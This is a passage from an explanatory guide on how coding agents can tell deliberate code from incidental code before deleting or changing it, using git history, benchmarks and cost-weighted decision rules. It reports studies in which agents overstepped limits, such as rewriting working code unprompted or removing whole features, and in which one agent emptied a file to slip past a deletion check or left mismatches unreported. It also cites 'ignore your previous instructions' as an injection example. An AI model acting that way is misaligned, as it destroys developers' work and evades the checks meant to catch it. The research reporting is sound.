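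That share would probably be lower on ordinary tasks. The researchers first chose 63 pieces of deleted code, found that the benchmark's listed tests covered 24 of them, and built the 34 tasks from the remaining 39. The tests were therefore unlikely to check the deletion. Ebrahimi and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the 29 patches may be valid repairs that didn't need the deletion.

### When deletion is the whole task

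In those repairs, a model had to find the fault and decide that something should be deleted. Ebrahimi and colleagues next built CanItDelete, a benchmark that removes both difficulties. It has 200 tasks from real commits, and in each one a model must delete code from one file and add nothing. The researchers picked the hardest edits they could find, with a median of 34 lines to delete from four separate places in a file of about 1,550 lines.

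Claude Opus 4.8 did best of twelve models, with 79.0% of tasks correct, and the weakest model managed 18.0%. In 69.8% of all failures, some of the code that should have gone was still there. The researchers then gave five of the models more and more help. Telling them outright to delete the code and not work around it hardly mattered, and pointing to the relevant functions helped only a little. Marking the exact lines helped every model:

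| Model | Correct with the plain request | Correct with exact lines | Exact lines given, but some of them kept | Exact lines deleted, but with another invalid edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 97.7% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5% | 87.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 85.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 80.5% | 3.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 56.5% | 17.5% | 26.0% |

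The row for Opus covers only 173 tasks because of technical failures. The last column consists mostly of cases where a model deleted more than it was asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did this or made some other unwanted edit about as often with the exact lines as without them, while Opus almost stopped when it had them.

Training a small model on deletions made it leave code behind less often but over-delete more often. Ebrahimi and colleagues added 12,821 deletion examples to the model's training data, about 0.7% of the total. The share of CanItDelete tasks in which it left code behind fell from 80.4% to 66.5%, and its success rate rose from 6.5% to 13.7%. Over-deletion rose from 10.6% to 16.8%. This was one experiment on one model, which was already much weaker than the others.

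An agent with permission to delete something should therefore check its own diff as well as the tests. It can search for any code it meant to remove but left behind, perhaps under a new condition, and then read every deleted line to confirm that it belonged to the request. The 14 tests would probably fail if the agent deleted `UPLOAD_TIMEOUT = 37` along with an unused function in `upload.py`, but they would all pass if it only changed the 37 to 30 while removing the function.

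## Checking whether a deliberate choice still holds

The evidence so far suggests that Larkin set item A to 37 on purpose in March 2024, but it doesn't show that anyone would choose 37 today. A commit message records what its author believed at the time, and it stays the same when the facts change. A detailed message can make an outdated choice look safer than it is, because a reader who finds a good reason may not check whether it still applies.

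An agent can check whether a choice still holds in three steps:

1. Identify the reason recorded for the choice. For item A, the commit message supplies it: the gateway drops connections at 40 seconds.
2. List what that reason depended on, such as a limit, a bug or a library version.
3. Find out whether any of those things has changed since.

For item A, the agent can start by searching the messages of later commits:

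```
$ git log -i --grep=gateway --date=short --format='%ad %s' b52e90c4..HEAD
2024-11-14 Send uploads through the new gateway
```

Eight months after Larkin's commit, someone replaced that gateway in a commit that didn't touch `upload.py`, so `git blame` and the searches for later edits to the line would miss it. If the operators had made the change outside the repository, there might be no commit at all, so finding none wouldn't show that the reason still holds.

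A new gateway doesn't necessarily make uploads faster, so the agent still has no reason to round 37 down to 30. Whether 37 is still a good value depends on the new gateway's limit. If the limit is 60 seconds, 37 would still work but could be raised. If it is 35, the gateway would cut off slow uploads before the program gave up, which Larkin was trying to prevent. An agent that copied the commit's reason into a comment without checking the new limit would add a false statement to the code.

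### Workarounds and flags that outlive their purpose

Some code has a comment that states when it should be removed. For example, a developer who works around a bug in another component may write "remove after issue 512" beside the workaround. *Wait For It* (2019) calls such comments "on-hold". An agent can look up the issue to see whether the workaround is still needed.

*Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt* (Maipradit, Lin and colleagues, 2020) measured how long on-hold comments outlast the issues they are waiting for. It found 133 such comments in ten open-source Java projects. Developers had removed 93 of them, 30 after the issue was resolved and 54 before. About 53% were removed on the day of the resolution and 13% more than a year later, though these percentages apparently refer to the 30, so the 13% is about four comments. Of the 40 comments still in the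 code, ten were waiting for issues that developers had already fixed.

A closed issue doesn't settle what to do with the code. According to one comment in Hadoop, a data-processing system, a method's return type would change once an issue was complete. The type had already changed, so only the comment was out of date. According to another, a method should be deprecated (marked for eventual removal) along with a certain package. The related issue had closed long before, but nobody had marked the method. In a third comment, a developer wrote that an exception was "probably not expected here anymore but keeping it for now". The developer had seen the original reason lapse and made a new decision to keep the code.

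Feature flags, which switch unfinished or experimental features on and off, are also usually temporary. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, traced them through the histories of Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, and GitLab, a development platform. The median lifespan was 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab, or about six releases in each. A year-old flag is therefore ordinary in Kubernetes but old in GitLab. Eight active flags in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab have already lasted longer than any flag their project has removed.

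These figures measure a flag's whole life, not the time since it stopped being useful. One of the eight Kubernetes flags has guarded a feature in alpha testing since 2019, so it may still be needed. A recorded expiry is better evidence than age. Kubernetes developers write comments such as "GA in 1.33 -> remove in 1.36", meaning that the feature became generally available in version 1.33 and the flag should be removed in 1.36. An agent can compare the removal version with the current one. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) describes a stricter method, the "time bomb", in which a test fails or the program doesn't start if the flag is still there after its expiry date.

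Deprecated code can be harder to recognise because it often still runs. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a combat system that developers had moved to computed statistics, though the system's specification still named the old fields. An agent followed the specification and routed damage calculations through the deprecated path. The code looked correct, and only testing revealed the error.

### Stale instruction files as a measured case

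Researchers have measured this problem most directly with instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, which coding agents read for guidance on a project. A line in one of these files is usually deliberate, but it can become outdated when the code changes. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, give an example from Supabase, a database platform. For 13 days after its dashboard moved to version 19 of React, a library for building interfaces, an instruction file still listed version 18.

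In an experiment published in October 2026, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects. Each project's instruction file asked for one convention where all the existing code used another, such as `print` and `logging`. They tested Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol. The task in each project was to add a feature that involved four or five such choices. Each agent attempted every project four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file and twice without it, for 320 runs in total. This sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency.

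| | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the stale file. Claude Code usually noticed the conflict, but in the 79 runs where it reported one, 86.2% of its choices still matched the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. With the sentence, the tests passed in every run.

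Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) found in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* that agents followed a written standard over contradicting code in all 39 trials, even when the standard asked for worse code. Agents wrote the better form in 100% of decisions with a correct standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with a stale one.

### Why agents follow the file

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. Claude Code inserts `CLAUDE.md` into the conversation as an instruction, with a notice that the agent must follow it exactly. The code arrives later, as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" can't redirect an agent. A line such as "use `print` for progress messages" may only have described the code when someone wrote it, but it is phrased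 as a command, so it keeps its priority after it stops being true. On this account, the added sentence works because it also arrives as an instruction and covers exactly this conflict.

The results fit that explanation but don't isolate it, because an explicit order to follow the code would probably have changed the agents' choices whatever the cause. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made all the existing code conflict with a requested form and put a code example of that form in the task description, so the example also reached the model as an instruction. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the example alone succeeded in none of 15 runs on one choice, while a written rule that claimed priority over existing code succeeded in all 15. This complicates the explanation, since arriving as an instruction was evidently not enough there. It seems to matter whether the instruction says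 which source takes precedence.

### When an agent acts on a stale line

A stale line doesn't affect every task. In November 2026, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three stale lines from real repositories. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed planted bugs with each line left stale, corrected or removed, for 732 runs in total. With the stale version in place, the agents used the outdated path this often:

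| What the stale line gave | Runs that used the old path |
|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 |
| A procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 |
| The location of some code | 0 of 84 |

The agents used a line when the task led them to what the line named and gave them no other starting point. In the first group, they had to run the tests to check each fix, but no task in the last group needed the file with the outdated location.

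In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale test command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. The test folder had moved, but the shell reported success because Sonnet had piped the output through another command. Testing only the final code would have missed this problem, since the agents fixed the bug in nearly every run. An agent that changes item A's value to see whether a test fails should therefore confirm that some tests ran.

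No agent corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Agents used an old path in 133 runs and mentioned the mismatch in the final reply in only 21 of those. Correcting the line stopped all use of the old path. Deleting the line didn't always work, because agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code in 20 of 80 runs on the procedure tasks. The study covers only three lines and one company's models, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

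A script can detect a missing folder, but someone has to decide whether a convention still holds. For example, `print` and `logging` both work, so choosing which one the project should now use takes judgement.

### When the code is the outdated side

An agent that follows Xu and Wu's sentence always chooses the code over the file. That was correct in their projects because they had made the file outdated in all 40. In a migration, the code can be the outdated side, because a team may write down the new convention first and then convert the code over several months. An agent that always follows the code would keep adding code in the old convention that the team is trying to remove.

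In a half-finished migration, such an agent may not even find a clear answer. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) describes agents' migrations in which some functions were new and others still called the old implementation, yet the behavioural tests passed. Zhu and colleagues simulated this mixture with three existing files closely related to the new code, and told the agents to follow existing conventions. When one, two or three of those files used the alternative form, the agents adopted it in 21%, 49% and 96% of runs. With GPT-6 Sol, moving two examples to different files also raised adoption from none of 15 runs to all 15.

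So a fixed preference for either side will sometimes be wrong. Reporting each conflict, which is part of what Xu and Wu ask for, is useful in both cases because the user can then correct whichever side is outdated.

The history can help show which side that is. Suppose the example's `AGENTS.md` said "Keep timeouts in `settings.toml`", while `UPLOAD_TIMEOUT` is still in `upload.py`. The team might have abandoned `settings.toml`, or it might not have converted `upload.py` yet. An agent can compare the dates of the two lines and then look at which way recent commits have moved timeouts:

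```
git log -S'settings.toml' --date=short --format='%ad %s' -- AGENTS.md
git log -p -i -G'timeout *=' -- '*.py' settings.toml
```

| Instruction line | Recent commits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Newer than the code's convention | Move timeouts into `settings.toml` | A migration is under way and `upload.py` is behind |
| Older than the code's convention | Move timeouts out of `settings.toml` | The instruction is stale |
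| Newer than the code's convention | Move nothing | The migration has stalled or not begun |

The agent needs the date of the line rather than the file, because a recently edited file can still contain an old instruction. The three stale lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied had remained through 2, 13 and 4 later edits to their files. Line dates can also be misleading. Kubernetes developers sorted their feature flags alphabetically in April 2022, so plain `git blame` may give that date for a flag that is years older. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) notes that on GitHub, the age of a moved file counts from the move.

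Recent commits can also reflect what agents copied instead of what the team decided. If agents have been following a stale file, new code will match it and make it look current. If they have been copying old code, an active migration may appear to be reversing. Commits that convert existing code are better evidence than new code, but Codex CLI's 20 rewrites show that an agent can also convert code unprompted. The best evidence is a conversion commit whose message or linked issue gives a reason for the change.

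None of these experiments tested whether comparing dates and recent commits helps an agent choose the right side. Xu and Wu studied only outdated files, and Zhu and colleagues varied the number and placement of examples but not their age. The closest work is probably *SWE-Time* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well agents understand a repository's development over time. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) gives agents past decisions together with the conditions that motivated them. For item A, such a record would pair the 37 with the gateway's 40-second limit, but the agent would still have to discover that the gateway no longer existed.

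## Weighing the signals and deciding what to do

The agent now has a commit message about a gateway that no longer exists (item A), an edit saved between two debug logs (item B) and an untracked file that a scheduled job refers to (item C). To decide what to do, it has to judge how much weight to give each signal and how bad each possible mistake would be.

| Signal | What it shows when present | What its absence shows | Commonest failure | Cost to check | Basis for trusting it |
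|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted edit or untracked file | There may be no other copy | A commit may explain the state | Reading "uncommitted" as "unwanted" | Seconds | Judgement |
| Matching mtimes | The files probably come from one piece of work | Little | A clone, formatter or sync wrote them all | Seconds | Judgement |
| Ignore rule with the exact file name | Someone kept this file out on purpose | Almost nothing | Treating a broad pattern as a choice | Seconds | Judgement |
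| Commit from `git blame` | Where to look for a reason | The line is uncommitted | Stopping at a formatting commit | Seconds to minutes | Measured for bugs, not for intent |
| Message with a reason for the line | Someone chose the line | Little, as many choices go unexplained | The message describes another change in the commit | A minute | Surveys of developers |
| Review comment on the line | A second person considered it | Little | Treating approval of the whole change as approval of the line | Minutes | Related measurement of intended effects |
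| Revert that restores the value | Someone rejected the alternative | Little | The revert targeted another change | A minute | Judgement |
| Author's name and role | Whom to ask | The same, if only a bot is named | Shared or default git identity | Seconds | Judgement |
| Agent trailer | An agent had some part in the commit | Very little | Tools omit it or users turn it off | Seconds | Measured for authorship, not for intent |
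| Reference from elsewhere | Something may depend on the state | Probably unused, if the search was wide | The program builds the name from strings | Seconds to hours | Measured for unused Java methods |
| Test that fails after a change | The test depends on current behaviour | Little in a poorly tested module | The test recorded whatever the code did | Minutes | Measured on deliberately broken code |
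| Recorded reason that still holds | The choice is probably current | The choice may be outdated, but not accidental | The facts changed outside the repository | Minutes to hours | Measured for instruction files |

None of the studies behind the last column measured how often a signal accompanies deliberate code. Pradel's test of Testora came closest, but it judged the effects of whole changes. An agent therefore has to estimate the likelihood ratios itself and shouldn't give much weight to small differences between them.

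### The order of checks and when to stop

1. Decide whether the request covers the item. If it doesn't, leave the item alone, mention it if it looks harmful, and stop.
2. Run `git status` and `git diff`, and note the mtimes before saving anything. If no commit contains the item, go to step 5.
3. Run `git blame`, look past formatting commits, and find the commit that set the line.
4. Read that commit's message and diff. If the message gives a specific reason for this line, stop looking for intent and go to step 7.
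5. Search every type of file for references. If something still uses the item, stop considering deletion.
6. If a change still seems justified, try it in a separate working tree and run the tests. If a test states a requirement, keep to it.
7. Check whether the recorded reason, if there is one, still holds.
8. Act, ask, or leave the item as it is and report it.

An agent thinking of deleting a committed file should do step 5 right after step 2. A text search takes seconds, and for item C it found the most important line.

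The agent can also stop checking once no remaining result would change what it does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the same point about questions, which have no value as information if the answer would change no belief, permission or later action. Once the agent has read the commit message of `b52e90c4`, it won't round 37 down to 30 whatever the test results are, so it doesn't need to run the tests. Checking the gateway is still worthwhile because the result affects what the agent tells the developer.

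### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Odds make it easy to combine signals. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and an 80% chance is odds of 4, because the state is four times as likely to be deliberate as incidental. The agent starts with the odds before any check and multiplies by each ratio:

odds after the checks = odds before × first ratio × second ratio

Suppose item A starts at odds of 1. The commit message has a ratio of 10, and the operators' old records, which confirm the 40-second limit in March 2024, have a ratio of 2. The odds become 1 × 10 × 2 = 20, or a 95% chance that the value is deliberate. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the starting odds. If only one odd constant in ten were deliberate in this project, the odds would start at 1/9, and the same evidence would give a 69% chance.

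Multiplying works only if each ratio adds something new. Suppose item A's commit had looked much worse, with the message "wip", a time of 2 a.m. and an author who rarely contributes. Here are some invented counts for 200 odd constants:

| Sign | Of 100 deliberate constants | Of 100 incidental constants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message says only "wip" | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Commit made at night | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
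| Author rarely contributes | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| All three together | 6 | 24 | 0.25 |

An agent that treats the signs as independent multiplies 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 and gets odds of about 0.016, or a 1.5% chance that the constant is deliberate. But the last row shows that 6 of the 30 constants with all three signs are deliberate, which is 20%, or 13 times the agent's estimate.

The signs overlap because one hurried night's work can produce all three. Among constants with a "wip" message, 60% of the deliberate ones and 60% of the incidental ones also have the other two signs. Once the agent has read the message, the hour and the name therefore don't help it tell deliberate constants from incidental ones. The correct second ratio compares only constants that already show the first sign.

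Medical testing has the same problem. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* says that multiplying the results of two tests is justified only if the tests are based on different biology. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a bowel cancer test that detected 90% of cases. Repeating the test would raise detection to 99% if the results were independent, but the review considers correlation more plausible, which would lower that figure.

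A simple precaution is to give each commit one ratio, based on its strongest signal, and multiply it only by the ratios for evidence with a separate origin. The gateway operators' records count separately from Larkin's message because different people made them for a different purpose. If an agent wrote a line, a comment, a test and a commit message in one session, all four count as one piece of evidence.

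### When removal is worth the risk

Even a good estimate of the probability doesn't settle whether to remove something, because one mistake may cost far more than the other. (Removing here includes changing a value back.) Let *p* be the probability that the state is deliberate, *L* the cost of wrongly leaving incidental state in place, and *D* the cost of wrongly removing deliberate state. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

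cost of removing = *p* × *D*

cost of leaving = (1 − *p*) × *L*

Removing is cheaper when *pD* < (1 − *p*)*L*. Adding *pL* to both sides gives *p*(*L* + *D*) < *L*, so the agent should remove the state only if

*p* < *L* ÷ (*L* + *D*)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* treats the general problem of making decisions when different errors carry different penalties.

Suppose leaving a stray constant does 1 unit of harm, since it only confuses a reader, and wrongly changing a deliberate one does 50, since someone has to trace failed uploads weeks later. The limit is then 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. The agent that multiplied the three signs as if they were independent would change the constant, because its estimate of 1.5% is below the limit. At the correct 20%, the expected harm is 10 from changing it and 0.8 from leaving it.

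The agent can also use the limit to decide when to stop checking. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and a limit of 2% is odds of 0.02, so the agent would need further evidence with a ratio below 0.08. A missing test isn't strong enough evidence, even in a well-tested module. Unless the agent expects to find much stronger evidence, it can stop checking and leave the constant as it is.

This rule needs calibrated probabilities, a requirement that the documentation for scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, also states for a similar cost-based threshold. If an agent gives items a 2% chance of being deliberate, about 2 in 100 of them should turn out to be. Checking that would take hundreds of labelled cases, and Lyu and colleagues' model assigned high confidence to most of its sampled mistakes. With a 2% limit, an agent should almost never remove something on its own judgement.

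Agents make mistakes in both directions. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave three Claude models 25 pull requests with planted defects, such as violations of a project's architecture rules, and ran each model five times on each pull request. Working alone, Fable removed the whole feature in 44 of 125 runs (35%), Sonnet in 31 and Haiku in 13. Agents usually kept the feature when a separate check reported deletions to them, but in one run an agent emptied the file instead of deleting it, which the check didn't cover.

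In *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026), 95.6% to 100% of the agents' edits were valid code, but the agents often removed different logging code than the developers had. In the benchmarks of Yuan and colleagues and Ebrahimi and colleagues, agents also left in much of the code they should have removed. Telling an agent to be bolder or more careful would therefore fix one kind of mistake but probably worsen the other.

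Passing tests don't make *D* small either. *The Order Is the Guarantee* (2026) proposes a tool that deletes code and accepts each deletion only if the tests pass. The paper warns that such deletions can still remove logging, monitoring, security checks or rare behaviour that no test exercises.

### Making a mistake cheaper

An agent can raise the limit by making a wrong removal easier to undo. In this table *L* is always 1, and all the costs are invented:

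| Change | *D* | Remove only if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the only copy of a file | 50 | 2% |
| Delete it after making a backup that the developer knows about | 2 | 33% |
| Change a committed line among twenty other edits | 50 | 2% |
| Change the same line in a commit of its own | 9 | 10% |

A separate commit lets `git bisect` identify the change and `git revert` undo it without touching the other edits. It still wouldn't justify changing the constant that has a 20% chance of being deliberate.

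A backup reduces only the harm from losing the file's contents. If the agent copied `upload_old.py` elsewhere and then deleted it, the scheduled job would still fail that night. If the harm from a missed night of uploads were 20, *D* would be at least 20, and the limit would stay under 5%.

The backup must also survive the mistake it protects against. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the original data and the recovery data. A copy of item C beside the original has this weakness, since one `git clean` could delete both. Copying it with `cp -p` to a directory outside the repository is safer and also keeps the file's mtime.

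Vaughan (2026), in *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI*, recommends a throwaway branch for riskier work. The agent makes its changes there, and the developer either merges the branch or deletes it. This protects the committed code on the main branch but could harm items B and C:

- If the agent deletes `upload_old.py` while on the throwaway branch, the file disappears from disk. Switching back to the main branch doesn't restore it, because no commit contains it.
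- If the agent commits all of `upload.py` on the branch, the commit includes `VERIFY_TLS = False`. Switching back then puts `True` on disk, and deleting the branch leaves the developer's edit only in a commit that git may eventually discard.

A separate working tree avoids both problems if the agent works only there.

### When to ask

A question can settle what no further search would, but it costs the developer some time. If the answer is reliable, asking is worthwhile when it costs less than both removing and leaving:

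cost of asking < the smaller of *p* × *D* and (1 − *p*) × *L*

Asking is most useful when leaving the code and changing it are both risky. Leaving the constant that has a 20% chance of being deliberate carries an expected loss of only 0.8, compared with 1 for asking about it, so the agent can leave it and mention it in the final report.

Sometimes the answer is also somewhere in the records. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model the choice between searching and asking. Let *r* be the probability that the records contain the answer, and *s* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

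*r* *s* (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup> ÷ (1 − *r* + *r* (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

If *r* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of finding the answer, and the chances for the next five are 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and 2% if every earlier search has failed. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there at all, so an agent with nothing else to do should search until a certain number of searches have failed, then ask.

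How many searches the agent should run before asking depends mainly on how disruptive the interruption is. In Wang and colleagues' example, the penalty is 0.1 for each search, 1 for each period of delay and 1 for answering, and the person is available half the time. The agent should ask immediately if the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8.

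An agent with other work to do may have reason to ask sooner, since the person can answer while it works. The agent can keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In a simplified version of the model, where one search settles whether the records hold the answer, adding one unit of other work raised the chance that the person had to answer the question from 50% to 75%, but asking early was still the better policy. The model assumes that the agent knows *r* and *s* and that every answer is correct, so its exact thresholds won't carry over to a real repository.

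OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 describes a similar arrangement where the model can send a question through a separate tool and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It also suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them. An agent tidying `upload.py` could ask about item B at the start and work on the rest of the module while it waits.

Some agents have no one to ask. In a prompt from OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025), the agent normally requests approval before an `rm` or `git reset` that the user didn't ask for, but in one setting it must never request approval and has to finish the task alone. In that case, the agent should leave uncertain items in place and list them in its final message.

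### What too many questions cost

Questions help when a request leaves something out. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) removed information from real software issues, and an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), interaction with a user improved results on incomplete requests by up to 74%, but the models struggled to tell which requests were incomplete. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions and may also ask ones the requirements already answer.

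Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that performance often levelled off or fell with more questions, partly because the extra answers added irrelevant information. They trained a small model to ask about facts that affect the task and that a user could plausibly know. It matched GPT-5's 36.8% success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions per issue, down from GPT-5's 5.1. The questions users could answer tended to be about behaviour they could observe, not the program's internal state. Another language model played the user, so the study didn't measure how much the questions would annoy real users.

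Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, estimated the cost to the user. Each question cost at least one unit, and more if it was hard to read or not worth asking, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. They tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users and different limits on the number of questions:

| Limit per task | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
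|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 80% |

Just telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the cost by 16%. Some models also used their questions much better than others. On telecom support tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions on average and gained 31.9 points over not asking, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5.

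Zhang and colleagues checked whether the measure reflected real effort by having two annotators compare pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When the annotators saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time. The balance between asking and not asking may be different in coding tasks, because failing to ask one question can lead to a deleted file.

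Discouraging questions too strongly can also hurt overall performance. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more from each question when its instructions presented the user as an executive rather than a supervisor waiting to help (0.13 against 0.09 on the paper's measure), but its overall score was lower (56% against 64.9%).

In the example, the agent needs to ask only whether B is still needed, because only the developer knows that. It can decide what to do with A and C from what it has found.

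### Deciding the three items

Item A stays at 37. Larkin chose that value deliberately, but for a gateway that is now gone, so the agent should report that someone needs to check it against the new gateway's limit. Changing it would be a decision about how the program should behave, which goes beyond tidying.

Item B is undetermined, because the debug logs suggest a temporary edit but don't show whether the developer has finished with it. The agent should leave the edit in place, keep it out of the commit, and ask the developer, who owns the edit and can answer in seconds. The request to tidy the module doesn't authorise the agent to undo the edit, even though weighing the consequences alone might favour reverting. An insecure upload could do far more harm than having to retype one word. The agent could ask, "Do you still need certificate checks off in `upload.py`? I've left your edit in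 place and kept it out of my commit."

In its question, the agent mentions something the developer can recognise, asks for one decision, and says what it has done in the meantime. If the developer doesn't answer, the agent leaves the edit on disk and puts the warning at the top of its final report, because the program is unsafe to use until someone restores `True`.

Item C is in use. The agent finds in the scheduler's log that the job in `jobs.yaml` ran `upload_old.py` from this directory at 2 a.m. and finished without an error. The file should stay, and the agent should suggest committing it so that fresh clones include the job's script. Before anyone commits it, the agent should check it for passwords, which would be hard to remove from the history. The developer may prefer to point the job at `upload.py` instead, but that change would need its own test.

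### Recording the reason

If the agent records what it has found, the next reader won't have to repeat the search. A comment is the best place for something that a person should know before editing a line. For item A, the agent could propose:

```
# b52e90c4 set this below the old gateway's 40 s limit.
# 2024-11: new gateway. Its limit is not yet checked.
UPLOAD_TIMEOUT = 37
```

The comment gives the original reason, what has changed, and what still needs to be checked. It leaves open whether 37 is right for the new gateway. Whoever checks the limit should then update the comment or, better, add a test that compares the timeout with the limit.

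Stetsenko prefers commit messages to comments, because comments are often inaccurate and a message stays attached to the change it explains. But a fixed message can't reflect later events, as item A shows. It makes sense to give the reason for a change in the commit message and put anything that must stay up to date in a comment.

Item C needs a message that doesn't make the file look better understood than it is. Besides the trailers shown earlier, Stetsenko's format has one for the author's confidence and one for related commits. If the developer agrees to commit the file, the message could be:

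```
Track upload_old.py, which a scheduled job runs

jobs.yaml runs this file, but git did not track it.
The contents are unchanged.

Constraint: The job needs the file at this path
Confidence: low (original purpose unknown)
Not-tested: Whether upload.py could replace it
Related: 3fe0a71c
```

The last line names the commit that added the job. A later agent can list the constraints recorded for the file with one command:

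```
git log --format='%h %(trailers:key=Constraint,valueonly)' -- upload_old.py
```

Failed searches are worth recording too, with their date and scope. "No references found" doesn't help the next reader much, because they can't tell whether the search included configuration files. "No Python imports; `jobs.yaml` runs it" would have saved most of the work on item C. The record should also separate what the agent saw from what it inferred, so that nobody later mistakes a guess about Larkin's reasons for Larkin's own explanation.

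The best way to record item B depends on the developer's answer. If the test is over, the developer can restore `True` and doesn't need to record anything. If they regularly test against a local server, the program could read the setting from an environment variable that leaves verification on by default. The developer could then turn verification off for one session without editing `upload.py`, so the next agent to run `git status` would not find an unexplained change there.
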